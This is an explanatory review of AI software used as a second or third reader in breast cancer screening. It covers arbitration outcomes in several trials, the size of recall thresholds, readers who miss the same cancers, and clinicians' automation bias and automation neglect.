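The AI's potential benefit was earlier detection of interval and next-round cancers. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 women with these cancers, and the human arm had flagged about 51. Arbitration reduced the totals to about 31 and 21, cutting the AI arm's lead from about 73 possible early diagnoses to about 10. Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

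In return, arbitration removed most of the false alarms. It raised specificity by 8.6 percentage points in the AI arm and 5.2 in the human arm. After arbitration, the AI arm's sensitivity was 1.2 points higher than the human arm's (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2), and its specificity was 0.3 points higher. Both results met the study's test for non-inferiority, which allowed the AI arm to be up to 5 points worse. That limit is loose for specificity, because a 5-point fall would have more than doubled the number of healthy women recalled, but the actual result was well within it.

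Arbitrators also missed cancers when no AI was involved. The human arm started at 100% for screen-detected cancers because the original service had recalled all these women. The study's pairs of qualified arbitrators, looking at the same images under the same rules, decided not to recall about 26 of them. The pairs lacked some information that the original arbitrators had, because the surviving paperwork did not always show where a reader had seen something suspicious. But some of the difference probably arose because these cases were close calls.

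*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss review of interval cancers, found that radiologists in ordinary practice had noticed an abnormality at the previous screen in 26.1% of the women and discussed it at a consensus conference. They sent about half of these women home without further tests, and the rest had tests that found no cancer.

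#### More work for fewer people

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of initial human readings for the women whose images the AI could process, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They rose by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements (from 891 to 2,158) and by 22% at the centre that already reviewed every proposed recall (from 2,558 to 3,125).

Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that ratio to the published counts gives a saving of only about a third at each centre. Either way, the extra arbitration can fall to different people from those whose reading time is saved. A service that is short of senior readers could save many hours of routine reading and still not have enough arbitrators.

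Rough (2026), in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*, reports that BreastScreen NSW in Australia will replace one of the two initial radiologists with software for all first-time screening mammograms, after a staged rollout in which callbacks fell by 20%. This is an improvement if the arbitrators are dismissing false alarms, but callbacks would also fall if they were dismissing early cancers, so the figure needs to be read alongside later data on interval cancers.

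### Were the overruled cancers human errors?

In 93 of the arbitrated cases, the AI had flagged a woman who had cancer and the pair decided not to recall her. Thirteen of these were screen-detected cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The AI's flag and the cancer diagnosis do not by themselves make these 93 decisions human errors.

Whether the flag gave the readers a good reason to recall a woman depends partly on where the boxes were. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked the cancer's true position for 84 of the 93 women.

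| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| The cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only places where there was no cancer | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, the readers correctly judged the tissue the AI had marked, which was healthy. The AI's "correct" flag was either a coincidence or a response to something its boxes did not show. Recalling these women might still have led to a diagnosis if the clinic had happened to find the cancer elsewhere in the breast, but the boxes gave the readers no reason to expect that.

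The case for human error is stronger for the 24 women whose only boxes were on the cancer, but the readers still had to tell those boxes apart from many false ones. The pairs overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had flagged a woman without cancer. Of the 2,400 flags they overruled in total, 93, or about one in 26, concerned a woman with cancer, so a reader who dismissed a typical flag would usually have been right.

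The 93 cases, where the readers most needed helpful boxes, also had more false ones. They averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without it. The readers said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the AI-arm cases they arbitrated.

Earlier mammograms also seem to have influenced the decisions to overrule the AI. A finding that has not changed in three years is less likely to be cancer, and the readers could check for such changes but the AI could not. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. The readers said these images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cases that had them (the paper's discussion gives 71%), but also in 60% of all the AI-arm cases that had them. Comparing images may have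 falsely reassured the readers about some slow-growing cancers, though these figures cannot show how often.

The 13 screen-detected cancers are the most likely errors, because in real life the service had recalled these women and found the disease. Nobody had acted on the images of the other 80 at the time either. Some of those cancers may have been visible to a careful reader, and it is reasonable to look for them among the 24 women with accurate boxes. The study does not support treating all 93 as cases where a clinician ignored a clear warning.

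Warren and colleagues suggest several ways to make the flags more useful. The software could show a confidence level for each box, label each finding as a mass or calcium deposits, and use earlier mammograms. Readers could also learn the outcomes of cases in which they overruled the AI. In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcium deposits.

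Another suggestion is to send women with a very high AI score straight to recall without arbitration, which would make the software's opinion final. A third option is to offer women with an uncertain flag extra imaging or an earlier next screen, so that arbitrators would no longer have to choose between a full recall and a three-year wait.

### When the AI disagrees with two humans

The GEMINI study tested an AI as an extra reader on live cases in Aberdeen in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women whose images were read by two people and a commercial system called Mia. Nobody saw the AI's result during double reading or the usual arbitration. If the final decision was not to recall but the AI had recommended recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the images with the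 AI's suspicious areas outlined. They were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious findings.

The AI produced 1,345 such flags, about one for every eight women. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Seven of the cancers were invasive. The positive predictive value of these additional recalls was 20%, close to the centre's usual 21.9%.

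Four of the 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration. A human reader had been suspicious, a third reader had decided not to recall the woman, and the AI's flag led to a new decision. In these cases, the software was a useful check on the arbitrator as well as on the first two readers.

GEMINI also recorded why the senior readers dismissed the other 1,290 flags. In 53.6% of cases, they saw no notable change from the earlier mammograms. In 30.2%, the marked area looked benign, and in 7.0% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. The remaining reasons included scars from surgery and areas that a clinic had already investigated. A service that kept such a record could explain why its readers dismissed a flag if the woman later developed cancer.

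Most dismissals were quick. The readers spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of the flags and recalled seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. They recalled a larger share of the women whose images they studied for longer. De Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that experienced readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and overrule it. That may be right, but three years of follow-up on the dismissed women was not yet available, so nobody can say how many of them had cancer.

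The study also simulated a combined design in which the AI would replace the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman was clear, and would act as an extra reader for the rest. This would have found 10.4% more cancers than ordinary double reading. The saving in work would depend largely on the size of the arbitration panel, with the number of human readings falling by 31% with one arbitrator per additional case, 25% with two and 19% with three. The live part of GEMINI found its cancers with two or three arbitrators, so the 31% in the paper's summary is for a smaller panel.

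#### Earlier and later tests of the same idea

A Hungarian screening provider introduced an older version of Mia as an extra reader in 2021. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases. In the first, one senior radiologist reviewed 396 cases the AI had flagged at a single site and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. In the second, three radiologists reviewed every flagged case at four sites, and one of them made the final decision. In the third, routine use, one of the three reviewed each flagged case alone. The provider moved to a stricter operating point before routine use because the radiologists could not handle so many flagged cases.

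*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, sent the AI's flags to the same consensus conference as the human readers' flags, as Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study had done. The software was Transpara, also used in MASAI. Any woman with its top score of 10 went to the conference, where two readers and a programme director made the decisions.

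The table counts only flags on women whom the human readers would otherwise have cleared. The Hungarian pilot column includes the single-site phase, which overlapped with the pilot.

| | Hungary, pilot | Hungary, routine use | Aberdeen | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens analysed | 9,112 | 15,953 | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Extra cases from AI flags | 1,024 | 1,186 | 1,345 | 861 |
| Extra recalls | 22 | 48 | 55 | 149 |
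| Extra cancers | 13 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Share of extra cases recalled | 2.1% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 17.3% |
| PPV of the extra recalls | 59% | 23% | 20% | 7% |

All four found a cancer in roughly one of every 80 to 120 extra cases, but the arbitrators differed widely in how many women they recalled. The German conference recalled about 15 women for each additional cancer, and the Aberdeen readers recalled five. One possible reason is that the Aberdeen readers reviewed the AI's flags as a separate group, knowing that their colleagues had cleared every woman in it. The software, operating points and countries also differed. Without follow-up of the flagged women who were not recalled, the lower recall rates could mean either better judgement or more missed cancers.

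Arbitrators take a human colleague's suspicion more seriously than an AI's. In a Northern Irish unit without AI, Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, found that consensus meetings recalled 312 of the 815 women whose readers disagreed, or 38%, and that 40 of those recalled had cancer. The difference does not prove prejudice against software, because about one in 20 of the 815 women had a cancer that the clinic then found, compared with one in 122 in Aberdeen.

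### Why simulated arbitration can mislead

Most research on AI as a second reader uses old mammograms and never asks anyone to arbitrate. When two radiologists agreed that a woman's mammogram was clear, her case never went to arbitration. If researchers replace one of those radiologists with an AI that flags it, they create a new disagreement but have no record of how an arbitrator would have settled it.

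The researchers must then assume what the arbitrators would have decided, and the result depends on that assumption as much as on the software. If they assume that arbitrators would have sent all such women home, the AI finds no additional cancers, however accurate its flags are. If they assume that arbitrators always recognise cancer, every correct flag counts as an early diagnosis.

A study of BreastScreen WA, Western Australia's breast screening programme, shows how much the assumption about arbitration matters. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* (2023) used 108,970 consecutive mammograms to estimate what would happen if an AI read alongside a radiologist. Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell later examined the same number of screens and found 20,120 on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed but no real arbitration had taken place. They randomly assigned recall decisions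 to these cases, ran the simulation 1,000 times, and varied how well the simulated arbitrators recognised cancer.

With perfect arbitrators, the programme would have found 7.30 cancers per 1,000 screens instead of 6.97, a gain of at most about 36 cancers in the whole group. For any improvement to be more than 95% certain, the arbitrators would have had to recall at least 63% of the women in these disputed cases who went on to have interval cancers, even if they missed none of the screen-detected cancers. If they caught only 80% of the screen-detected cancers, they would have had to recall at least 91% of the women with interval cancers. They also would have had to recall no more than 6.5% of the women without cancer to keep the recall rate from rising above the programme's 3.38%.

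The real arbitrators in London did much worse than 63%. In the AI arm, one or both readers had flagged about 44 women with interval cancers, and the arbitrators recalled 12 (27%). The software, countries and screening intervals differed, so this does not show that an AI would fail in Western Australia. But the simulation's more optimistic settings now seem unlikely when arbitrators are new to AI and see only boxes.

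Simulations are more useful for estimating how many disagreements there will be, since that requires only the readers' opinions. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, which simulated an AI second reader on 275,900 cases, also predicted more arbitration and less reading overall. Warren and colleagues found the increases at their two centres broadly in line with earlier simulations. Even these estimates assume that the human reader behaves as before. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations may underestimate the arbitration workload. A first reader who knows the other reader is an AI might flag more or fewer women, an effect that cannot be measured from old records.

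## When should a clinician overrule the AI?

An arbitrator has to accept or dismiss an AI's flag without knowing whether the woman has cancer. The decision depends on how likely cancer is given all the assessments, and on how the harm of an unnecessary recall compares with the harm of a late diagnosis.

### The recall threshold

Let p be the probability that a woman has a cancer the assessment clinic would find. Let b be the benefit of finding it now, and c the harm of recalling a woman who has no cancer, which includes anxiety, further tests and sometimes a biopsy. If sending her home counts as zero, then:

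Expected gain from recall = p × b − (1 − p) × c

The gain is positive when p × (b + c) > c, so recall her when **p > c / (c + b)**

A programme that considers one early diagnosis worth 49 unnecessary recalls has a recall threshold of 1/50, or 2%. If it considers one worth only 24, the threshold is 4%. Research can describe the harms of delayed diagnosis and unnecessary recall, but weighing them against each other is a value judgement. If the programme does not make that judgement, each arbitrator will make their own.

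The threshold is much lower than a programme's PPV, because PPV is an average that includes women with obvious tumours. Aberdeen's PPV of 21.9% does not mean that its arbitrators should send home a woman with a 10% chance of cancer.

The benefit b also varies between cancers. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. Human readers found 13 cancers that the AI missed, including four triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. If that pattern held elsewhere, clinicians should recall a woman flagged only by a human at a lower probability of cancer than a woman flagged only by the AI. But the study included just 115 cancers, and Lehnen and colleagues point out that AI support in MASAI increased detection of both slower-growing and more aggressive types.

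### Combining two opinions

To estimate p, a clinician can start with the probability of cancer before anyone reads the images and convert it to odds, p / (1 − p). The clinician then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each reader, which measures how strongly that reader's opinion points towards or away from cancer. The ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a flag and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative reading.

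In this invented example, 0.8% of women have cancer, so the prior odds are 0.008 / 0.992, or 0.00806.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for a negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80% | 92% | 10 | 0.217 |
| Human | 75% | 95% | 15 | 0.263 |

If only the AI flags a woman, her odds of cancer are 0.00806 × 10 × 0.263 = 0.0212, a probability of about 2.1%. If only the human flags her, they are 0.00806 × 15 × 0.217 = 0.0263, or about 2.6%. The probability is slightly higher when only the human flags her, even though the AI catches more cancers, because the human raises fewer false alarms.

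An AI flag on its own would mean a 7.5% chance of cancer, but a human reader's negative result lowers it to 2.1%. If the threshold for recall is 2%, the clinician should still recall the woman. If it is 3%, the clinician should overrule the AI, and should also accept the AI's negative result when only a human reader is suspicious.

The calculation therefore already includes the first reader's negative opinion, and an arbitrator should not count it a second time. Evidence that neither reader used can still change the probability. Suppose an earlier mammogram shows that the marked area has not changed for three years, and that this is true of 20% of AI-only flags on women with cancer and 60% of those on women without it. The odds of cancer then fall by a further two-thirds and the probability drops to 0.7%, which is a good reason to overrule the AI at either threshold.

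### When both readers make the same mistakes

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the AI is as likely to flag a cancer the human missed as one the human caught. That is implausible, because a faint tumour is hard for both to see. The assumption was far from true in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, where an AI set to flag the top-scoring 10% of examinations flagged 92.8% of the screen-detected cancers but only 38.2% of the interval cancers.

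Many of these shared misses are unavoidable. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI gave a low score to 19 of 46 interval cancers, and radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 12 of those 19, even in retrospect.

The next table applies the invented example to 100,000 women, 800 of whom have cancer. In the shared-misses columns, the AI and the human have the same sensitivity and specificity as before, but the number of cancers they both flag rises from 480 to 560.

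| Who flagged | Women without cancer | Cancers if misses are independent | Probability of cancer | Cancers if misses are shared | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 397 | 480 | 55% | 560 | 59% |
| AI only | 7,539 | 160 | 2.1% | 80 | 1.0% |
| Human only | 4,563 | 120 | 2.6% | 40 | 0.9% |
| Neither | 86,701 | 40 | 0.05% | 120 | 0.14% |

When the AI and the human reader tend to miss the same cancers, a flag raised only by the AI loses half its value, and one raised only by the human loses about two-thirds. At a threshold of 2%, this changes the right decision in both kinds of disagreement from recall to dismissal. The usual accuracy figures are the same whether or not misses are shared, so a hospital would need to know how often the AI catches cancers that its own readers miss.

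Readers can also raise false alarms about the same women. If both flagged the same 2,000 healthy women instead of 397, the probability of cancer after a double flag would fall from 59% to 22% in the shared-misses scenario.

A radiologist probably shares fewer false alarms with an AI than with another radiologist. The Norwegian simulation *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* set the AI to flag 5.8% of examinations, the same share as the average radiologist. Two radiologists sent 8.8% of examinations to consensus, while one radiologist and the AI would have sent 10.4%. These figures imply that two radiologists both flagged about 2.8% of examinations, but a radiologist and the AI only about 1.2%. Agreement from the AI that an examination is suspicious is therefore stronger evidence of cancer than agreement from a colleague, although the lower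 overlap creates more disagreements to settle.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests, in effect, averaging the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities. If each puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the average is also 20%, which is correct if both relied on the same shadow and interpreted it in the same way. If their evidence was completely independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios from the 0.8% prior would give 89%. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and a clinician cannot tell where from a single score.

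The ratios also change with the setting. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared two sets of readings of the same 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. The original radiologists flagged 34% during routine screening, while radiologists in a reader study, working without AI, flagged 59%. On these figures, a flag multiplied the odds of cancer by about 14 in routine screening but by only 2.5 in the study. A hospital that estimated its human readers' accuracy from a reader study could therefore badly misjudge how much weight to give their opinions.

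### Who raised the flag in ScreenTrustCAD

In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI from the company Lunit independently read each mammogram during live screening at a Stockholm hospital (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of them flagged a mammogram, the case went to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had outlined.

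*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later paper by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, breaks down the results for 54,991 women by who raised the flag. The last column is a prediction made by extending the invented likelihood ratios above to two radiologists with the same accuracy and multiplying them.

| Who flagged | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recalls | Cancers per 100 flagged women | Predicted by multiplying |
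|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 | 28 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 | 24 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 | 95 |

The predictions are far too high when several readers agree. Even if all 84 women whom the panel sent home after a triple flag had cancer, the rate would be only 46 per 100. Part of the gap may come from using invented accuracy figures instead of the trial's own, but shared false alarms probably explain much of it. They would also explain why two radiologists who agreed that a mammogram was suspicious were so rarely right when the AI had not flagged it.

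The panel recalled women flagged by one radiologist about three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, yet found fewer cancers in the radiologist-flagged group. The panel found one cancer for every 99 AI flags, compared with one for every 206 radiologist flags, which is a smaller advantage for the AI than the PPVs suggest. With only 28 cancers in the two groups, chance could explain a difference of that size.

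The type of cancer matters too. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a PPV for invasive cancer of 13% for AI-only flags and 3.07% for flags by one radiologist. That works out to about 11 invasive cancers from the AI's flags and 8 from the radiologists', so much of the AI's advantage per flag came from in-situ cancers, where overdiagnosis is a concern.

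#### The cancers missing from the count

The PPV and the number of cancers per flag both leave out cancers in women the panel did not recall, because only recalled women had further tests. The panel did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and 1,595 whom only one radiologist had flagged. If 1% of the 1,800 had cancer, that would add 18 cancers to those found among women only the AI had flagged, nearly doubling the total.

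Without those missing cases, the PPVs cannot show that the panel was biased against the AI. A panel that applied the same 3% threshold to everyone could still produce very different PPVs if, for example, the AI marked a few clearly suspicious areas among hundreds of harmless ones while the radiologists' flags were mostly borderline. Clearer evidence of a double standard would be a higher cancer rate among the AI-flagged women the panel dismissed than among the radiologist-flagged women it recalled.

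Dembrower and colleagues think the panel was "nudged" towards dismissing AI-only flags because it knew two colleagues had already found nothing. That knowledge is relevant evidence, as the likelihood ratios show, but a panel can give it too much weight. The researchers also accept that the panel may have dismissed these flags because the signs on the mammograms were "less obvious for a radiologist" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*).

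AuntMinnie also shows two cancers that only the AI had flagged. One had a score of 73 and had already spread to a lymph node. The other, a 6-millimetre invasive tumour, had a score of 54, just above the trial's cut-off of 53.4. The AI had marked the correct place in all 19 cancers that it alone flagged, but these were all cases in which the panel had found the mark convincing enough to recall the woman.

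The main report describes a planned 23-month follow-up to identify cancers that a radiologist or the AI had flagged and the panel had dismissed. The last women joined in June 2022, but in March 2025 the researchers still described the interval-cancer analysis as future work. That analysis could show how many cancers the panel dismissed after each kind of flag, but not how interval cancer rates differ between ways of reading, because all three readers assessed every woman.

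### Is the AI an epistemic peer?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally competent to answer it and, usually, have the same evidence. Some philosophers argue that peers who disagree should each become less confident, while others think a peer who has examined the evidence carefully may keep their original view. Grote and Berens applied this problem to medical AI. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes their central question: "how much weight should the clinician assign to the algorithm's diagnosis?"

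In breast screening, whether a clinician should overrule the AI depends partly on which clinician is reading the mammogram. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, counted how often each was right when the AI and a human reader disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | AI-only flags that were right | Human-only flags that were right |
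|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 67% | 80% |
| Senior residents | 72% | 72% |
| Junior residents | 73% | 63% |

On this evidence, the AI's flags were about as reliable as those of senior residents, less reliable than a consultant's and more reliable than a junior's. The percentages are high because the study contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. A lower cancer rate would reduce them all but would not change their ranking if the readers behaved the same way.

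A clinician and an AI often have different evidence, so even equal accuracy would not make them peers in the strict sense. Dembrower and colleagues say that any programme relying on an AI alone would first have to account for earlier mammograms, current symptoms and previous cancers. A clinician who knows about a new lump has a reason to overrule a negative AI result, even if the software is more accurate on average.

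Clinicians disagree about how the AI's expertise compares with their own. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about melanoma, some compared consulting the AI to asking a more expert colleague, and others to asking a peer or someone less expert. A few highly experienced clinicians used it only when they were still unsure after their own assessment.

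*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* objects on moral grounds to treating the AI as an equal. It argues that software cannot understand moral norms or take responsibility, so a clinician cannot transfer accountability to it. This is a good argument for keeping a person answerable for the decision, but it does not show how much the AI's output should count as evidence. Blood tests have no moral agency either, and doctors still change their minds because of them. Legal pressure to follow the AI is also separate from the evidence, because it does not change the probability of cancer.

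### Does agreement need as much scrutiny as disagreement?

Kempt and Nagel argue that when an AI contradicts a clinician, the clinician should seek a second opinion from another human. Breast screening already does this through arbitration. In the invented population where the two readers miss cancers independently, 12,382 women would need such a review, and 280 of them (about one in 44) would have cancer. Among the women neither reader flagged, one in 2,169 would have cancer, so disagreement is a sensible way to choose whose scans to review again.

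This rule can fail because the second human may make the same mistakes as the first. In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel recalled most of the women flagged by two radiologists but not by the AI, and found cancer in only one of every 40. A majority vote of the humans would have given too little weight to the AI's negative result.

Jongsma and Sand question whether the burden of proof should be heavier when the AI contradicts the clinician than when it confirms the clinician's view. Their concern is stronger if the readers tend to miss the same cancers. In the invented population, the women neither reader flagged would then include 120 cancers, as many as all the disagreements combined, and reviewing only the disagreements would miss all 120.

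Reviewing every agreed negative would still be hard to justify, since it would take about 720 reviews to reach each of those cancers, compared with about 100 for the disagreements. A programme could instead check a random sample to learn how often its readers and the AI miss the same visible cancers. It should also record whether the reader formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, because agreement is weaker evidence if the AI influenced that opinion.

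### Four fixed rules

A service could apply the same rule to every disagreement instead of weighing each case. The table applies four such rules to the 100,000 hypothetical women. In the table, the third reader recalls 91.2% of the disputed women who have cancer and clears 52.5% of those who do not, the same rates as the arbitrators in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*.

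| Rule | Cancers found if misses are independent | Cancers found if misses are shared | Unnecessary recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flag recalls | 760 | 680 | 12,499 |
| Both must flag | 480 | 560 | 397 |
| The human always wins | 600 | 600 | 4,960 |
| A third reader decides | 735 | 669 | 6,145 |

Recalling every woman flagged by either the human or the AI finds the most cancers, but it leads to more than twice as many unnecessary recalls as following the human alone. If the two tend to miss the same cancers, there are about 94 unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer found. The rule makes sense only for a programme with a very low threshold for recall.

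Requiring both the clinician and the AI to flag a case almost eliminates unnecessary recalls. But it lets the AI veto a clinician's suspicion, and in the independent scenario it misses 120 cancers that the clinician had flagged.

If the human always wins, the AI never changes a decision. With no third reader and independent misses, this rule is best only when the threshold lies between 2.1% and 2.6%. The programme should also recall women whom only the AI flagged if the threshold is lower, and recall only women whom both flagged if it is higher. If misses are shared, this rule is never the best, because an AI-only flag is then slightly more likely to be right than a human-only one.

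The third reader does better because they re-examine each case instead of applying the same answer to everyone. In the shared-misses scenario, using a third reader finds 69 more cancers than following the first human, with about 17 unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that arbitrators would treat an AI's flags as they treated those of human readers. The ScreenTrustCAD panel recalled only 4.6% of women whom the AI alone had flagged, far below the rate used in the table.

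The main ScreenTrustCAD report also allows a comparison using real recalls, with a human panel reviewing every flag.

| Initial readers | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 250 |
| AI alone | 861 | 246 |
| AI and one radiologist | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI and two radiologists | 1,716 | 269 |

Adding one radiologist to the AI led to 695 more recalls and 15 more detected cancers, or about 2.2 cancers per 100 extra recalls. If only recalls and cancers mattered, adding the radiologist would be worthwhile at a threshold of 2 cancers per 100 extra recalls, but not at 3. Dembrower and colleagues note that if AI alone did the initial reading, no physician would assess a large proportion of the mammograms, which raises questions about medical responsibility and public acceptance.

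All of these rules assume that the only choices are recall and dismissal. The ScreenTrustMRI trial tested a third option, an additional MRI scan, for women with a negative mammogram whom an AI had assessed as high risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan. MRI has its own costs and false alarms, so it needs its own threshold, but it gives clinicians another way to act on an AI's warning when they can see nothing on the mammogram.

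## Do clinicians in practice catch the AI's mistakes?

A rule that gives a clinician the final say protects patients only if the clinician can tell when the AI is wrong. Clinicians can err by accepting a wrong output, which is automation bias, or by rejecting a correct one. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the second error "algorithmic aversion".

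A hospital cannot easily measure either failure in routine work, because it may not learn for years which outputs were wrong. Researchers therefore use old images with known outcomes and plant errors in the AI's output. They can compare clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, or have clinicians assess the same images with and without the AI. The second method is more informative because it helps separate mistakes caused by the AI from those a clinician would have made anyway on a difficult image.

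The result also depends on which decision the researchers score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists wrong AI assessments of breast images and scored their classification of each image separately from their plan for the patient. Under this scoring, a trainee who classified an image correctly could still show automation bias by choosing the AI's wrong plan.

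### Accepting a wrong output

In the best-known experiment in mammography, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

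| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the supposed AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

These figures do not show how often radiologists would miss cancers in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. The researchers also set its error rate at 30%, and the ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment cannot show how many the radiologists would have misjudged unaided. Choosing the wrong category also does not always mean sending a woman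 with cancer home.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI, although it concerned bulging arteries in the brain rather than cancer. Nine readers assessed 20 scans, and some of the AI's marks were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience seems to offer some protection, but the groups were small.

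Eye tracking suggests how an AI could also lead readers to overlook a cancer it has not marked. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 breast screening radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. With the AI, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The researchers interpret this as a more efficient search, but that depends on the AI marking the right places. A cancer it leaves unmarked may lie in the tissue that now gets less attention.

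### Making poor use of a correct output

Radiologists can also fail to benefit from an AI that is more accurate than they are. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists and a chest X-ray model from 2019. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

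The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's, reducing the average gap by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

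Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model based on the odds used in the previous section:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = log(reader's own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output)

A reader who combines the evidence correctly has b = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for what the reader has already seen. If b is above 1, the reader gives the AI too much weight, which is automation bias. The radiologists in the experiment gave it too little weight (b below 1), which the researchers call "automation neglect".

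Automation neglect alone would reduce the AI's benefit without making any decision worse. Some decisions get worse because radiologists also make the mistake of treating the AI's output as independent evidence, even though it is based on the same X-ray they read.

In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 0.25. If the AI's output were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 10. But the output is partly based on the same shadow, so the correct multiplier is only 2, giving a probability of 33%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap but gives the output half the weight of independent evidence multiplies the odds by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. The resulting probability is 44%, so the radiologist has relied too much on the AI despite discounting it.

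#### Who benefits from AI

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same research. On a 100-point error scale, the effect of AI ranged from about 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, while the radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit, and the size of the AI's errors mattered more.

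Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more from AI than stronger ones either. They appeared to only when Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill and the benefit from AI on the same cases. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will probably do better on them the next time, with or without help. When the researchers used separate cases for the two measurements, the link between weaker skill and larger gains largely disappeared.

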